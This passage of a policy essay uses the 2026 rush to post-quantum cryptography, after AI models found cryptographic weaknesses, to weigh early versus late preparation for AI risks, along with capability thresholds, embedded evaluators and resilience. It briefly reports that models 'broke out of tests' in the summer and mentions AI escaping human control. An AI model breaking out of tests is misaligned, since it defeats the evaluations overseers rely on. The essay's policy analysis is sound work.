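Usually nobody knows whether the warning will come in time. If the chance that it will is *q*, waiting gains 1.9*q* on average, so it beats acting now only when *q* is above about 53%. A cheap first step can be better than either. Suppose a fifth of the money pays for a list of every system that needs replacing, and the list raises the chance of finishing in time from 25% to 75%. The average gain is then 0.1 × 0.75 × (20 − 0.8) − 0.2, or 1.24.

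| Strategy | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Act now | 1.00 |
| Wait, with a timely warning certain | 1.90 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of a timely warning | 0.95 |
| Wait, with a 25% chance of a timely warning | 0.48 |
| Pay for the first step, then wait | 1.24 |

The warning also has to persuade people quickly, because officials who are slow to act on it have less time to prepare. In early 2020, some officials took three weeks to act.

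### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. It protects web traffic, online banking and software updates, and it relies on mathematical problems with no publicly known fast solution. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds. Nobody has built such a computer, but cryptographers have developed "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics. NIST, the US standards institute, asked for designs in 2016 and finished its first three standards in August 2024.

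The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for when to start replacing today's cryptography. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years the switch will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break today's cryptography. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, it is already too late to protect everything. Suppose a hospital's medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 5, and today's cryptography will fail in 12. Records sent in year 5, just before the switch is complete, must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who copied them could read them in year 12, so the hospital should have started three years ago.

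A 2022 presidential memorandum set the first American deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, giving federal agencies 13 years, until 2035. In January 2025 President Biden told them to move "as soon as practicable", but President Trump removed that instruction in June (Livesay, 2025, *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO*). But Trump's order of 22 June 2026 brought the deadline for important federal systems forward by four to five years (The Hacker News, 2026).

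On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up immediately, because AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had promptly told the government. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

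| Organisation | Earlier target | New target | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (important systems) | 2035 | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures | June 2026 |
| Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company | 2029 | End of 2027 | December 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 | December 2026 |

### What was ready and what was not

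Thanks to the earlier work, everyone who heard the warning had something to switch to. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, no standard replacement would have existed. NIST took eight years to produce one. Within hours of the NSA's announcement, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, used Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to back a faster move to the existing standards.

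Much of the web had already made half of the change to post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for its customers' websites in 2022. By December 2026, 73% of human connections to its network used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Someone who records those connections today should not be able to use the newly found weaknesses to read them later.

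Engineers had prepared for quantum computers, and partly by luck, their defences also helped against flaws that AI found in the older mathematics (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers than the middle of a transition, when people are still choosing between designs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

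The other half of the change, authentication, has barely started. A browser checks that it has reached the right website by verifying a digitally signed certificate. The 73% of connections with post-quantum keys still use the old kind of certificate. An attacker who could forge signatures could pose as a bank or send malicious software updates. In April, Cloudflare (2026) warned that upgrading authentication would take "years, not months", because each system depends on many others and one forgotten key can let an attacker in. Organisations also have to turn off the old methods, then change every password and access token those methods protected.

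Cloudflare plans to issue post-quantum certificates from early 2027. Zorz (2026) reported that date in September, in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, so Cloudflare did not set it in response to the December news. Browser makers must still approve the certificates before browsers will trust them.

Many government agencies had not finished even the cheap first step of listing the cryptography they use. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes a May 2026 panel whose experts thought many agencies couldn't confidently name the cryptography protecting their own systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*, a federal adviser described agencies as ranging from unprepared to partly prepared. Without a list, an agency can't start with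 its most exposed systems, no matter how much emergency funding it receives.

Cryptographers could agree on what to do without agreeing about the danger. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that the most widely used elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) doubted this because the agency had recommended the same larger curves and RSA keys in earlier guidance. He added that nobody needed to settle the question before acting, and both men wanted a faster move to the new standards.

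The case also suggests that preparation time depends partly on priorities. In April, Cloudflare allowed itself at least 33 months to finish. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) cut that to about 13 months, citing research accelerated by AI. It has not yet met the new date, and a company with its expertise can hurry more easily than a water utility. But an organisation that says a change will take five years may mean five years at its present level of effort.

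Few other dangers from AI are this easy to prepare for. The replacement already existed, specialists broadly agreed that it was better, and hardly anyone stood to lose from it. Governments have no finished standard to adopt in preparing for AI systems that escape human control or for a sudden loss of office jobs.

### Commitments that depend on what a model can do

An AI company can promise to take specific precautions once a model reaches a specific ability. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

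One such threshold took effect on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The restriction is some evidence that such commitments can work, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good commercial reasons to release everything. But OpenAI might have restricted those abilities even without a commitment, since a major attack using Astra would also have been bad for the share sale.

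Thresholds are less useful when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them. METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had "plausibly" crossed an early warning threshold, which left room for the argument that a threshold is meant to prevent. Companies also write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and can change the rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The provision is understandable, because holding back alone may achieve little, but it lets the least careful company weaken everyone's commitments. The proposals before Congress would give some of these decisions to the government.

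Precautions at release also come too late for harm that happens earlier, as when models broke out of tests in the summer. The same OpenAI framework required safeguards during development for models at the critical level. A threshold that triggers safeguards during development must be set well below the dangerous level of ability, because a model can become much more capable between tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

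Outsiders can spot a dangerous ability sooner if they see models before release. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

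Access of this kind has already produced information that outsiders could not have found by themselves. METR used Anthropic's own evidence to estimate how much progress at the company had sped up, though Anthropic redacted much of that evidence before publication. Redactions can protect the public, since a detailed description of the new cryptographic weaknesses would help attackers, but they can also hide information that would embarrass the company. One remedy would be to give the full report to a government body that could check whether each redaction was justified.

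METR can only report what it finds, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Even regulators with that authority don't always use it effectively. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Embedded evaluators can shorten expectation lag, but they will not shorten action lag unless someone has agreed in advance what will be done if a report is bad.

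### Public forecasts

Repeated forecasts are most useful when someone's deadline depends on them. Researchers have regularly estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break common cryptography, and typical estimates had put such a machine in 2035 or later. Around the end of March 2026, Google announced a much faster method for attacking one popular elliptic curve, and another team, Oratomic, calculated that a certain type of machine could do it with only 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google and Cloudflare both moved their targets to 2029, and the federal government's June order followed.

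These forecasts were about quantum computers, but the December warning came from AI. An official who had followed every estimate would have prepared for this failure but expected quantum computers to cause it, probably at a later date. Deadlines also kept moving earlier, from 2035 to 2030 and, for some companies, to 2027. After several such changes, a planner should set a date earlier than the current forecast unless there is a reason to think the deadlines will stop moving earlier.

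Public forecasts may also get worse as a danger approaches. In late 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted that experts would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of how to break cryptography, for fear of helping adversaries. Cloudflare thinks that point has passed. Google proved it had a faster method without revealing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping even the exact dates of their discoveries secret. Forecasters who see only public evidence will therefore tend to underestimate how far such work has progressed.

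LEAP, the repeated survey of experts and the public, mostly covers AI's abilities and effects. Officials would also benefit from forecasts of warning time, the number of months between the first public sign that AI can do something dangerous and the first serious harm. In the example above, they should wait only if they think there is more than a 53% chance that the warning time will be long enough.

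### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help people withstand and recover from harm whichever forecast of AI turns out to be right. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

Preparations that also protect against existing threats are easier to justify because they recover part of their cost even if AI progress stalls. Suppose a hospital's new backup system costs $1 million and saves $900,000 by protecting it from ordinary criminals. Protection from AI-assisted attacks then has to be worth only the remaining $100,000. If the backups would prevent a $20 million loss from such an attack, they are worth buying as long as the chance of one is above 0.5%.

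In cryptography, the equivalent is "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without disrupting a service. An agile bank can respond in the same way to an attack from a quantum computer, an AI or a human researcher. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive who warns that agility will be hardest to build for critical infrastructure and organisations with little money or staff. General advice to be resilient does little for them without funding to carry it out.

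Late warnings are another reason to build resilience early. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency later described a rise in attacks that began in September. A hospital that started work when it read the letter would have had weeks to install protections that can take years, while one already following good security practice would, by the agency's account, have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

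Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and wide access to capable models, including openly released ones, so that no single failure leaves everyone exposed and defenders have good tools. They accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, which gives people who expect such systems a reason to object. Backups and incident reports are sensible under either view, but the case for open models depends on which view is correct. Resilience also requires that people can recover from the first serious failure, so some prevention has to come first if a failure could be irreversible.

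### What it costs to prepare too early

The most obvious drawback of preparing early is the expense. In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035 would cost $7.1 billion. The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Brace for $7.1 Billion Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports that much of that would go on replacing systems with algorithms built into their hardware, and that the figure excludes national security systems. Replacing equipment before it wears out adds to the bill, but so does waiting too long, because an agency that keeps buying old designs will have to replace those too. Purchasing rules are a cheap way to start the change. From 1 January 2027, for example, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

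Early adopters can also choose the wrong replacement. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's standards, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its Mythos Preview model had helped researchers weaken HAWK, another post-quantum design, which no production system used. Then, just before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published new mathematics that slightly reduced its long-term confidence in two of the standards NIST had already approved. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that attacks based on this mathematics would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Engineers can limit the risk of a wrong choice by combining an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long discouraged such hybrids for government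 systems, but in December it allowed a widely available one for the sake of speed.

False alarms reduce trust in governments. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, and a few hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to everyone. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. That cheap first step, as in the example above, would have kept most of the benefit of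 acting early without exposing anyone to side effects.

A vague warning can lose trust even when it is true. On 2 December the NSA described a "significant threat", while a joint statement from three government offices the same day denied any "immediate and widespread" one. Valsorda thinks the stronger message was for engineers and the calmer one for the public, but everyone could read both. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom officials had briefed, told people not to underestimate the news but said he could not give details. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lack of detail led to growing speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that somebody moved the contents of four Bitcoin wallets,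 inactive since the network's first year, hours after the warning.

If nothing visibly breaks in the next year or two, many people may remember December 2026 as a false alarm, even if faster preparation prevented the damage. More detail would have made the warning more convincing, but it could have helped attackers. Governments can ease this tradeoff by letting trusted outsiders confirm a secret finding, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did within a day or so, and by promising to publish the details once most systems are safe.

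Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215, which expanded investigators' power to demand records, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until March 2020. For years the NSA used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which that programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The expiry date did little to limit the power because legislators could extend it without showing that it was useful. A law that lets the government halt AI models in an emergency could require officials to publish evidence at each renewal, and could specify in advance the test results or safeguards that would end the halt.
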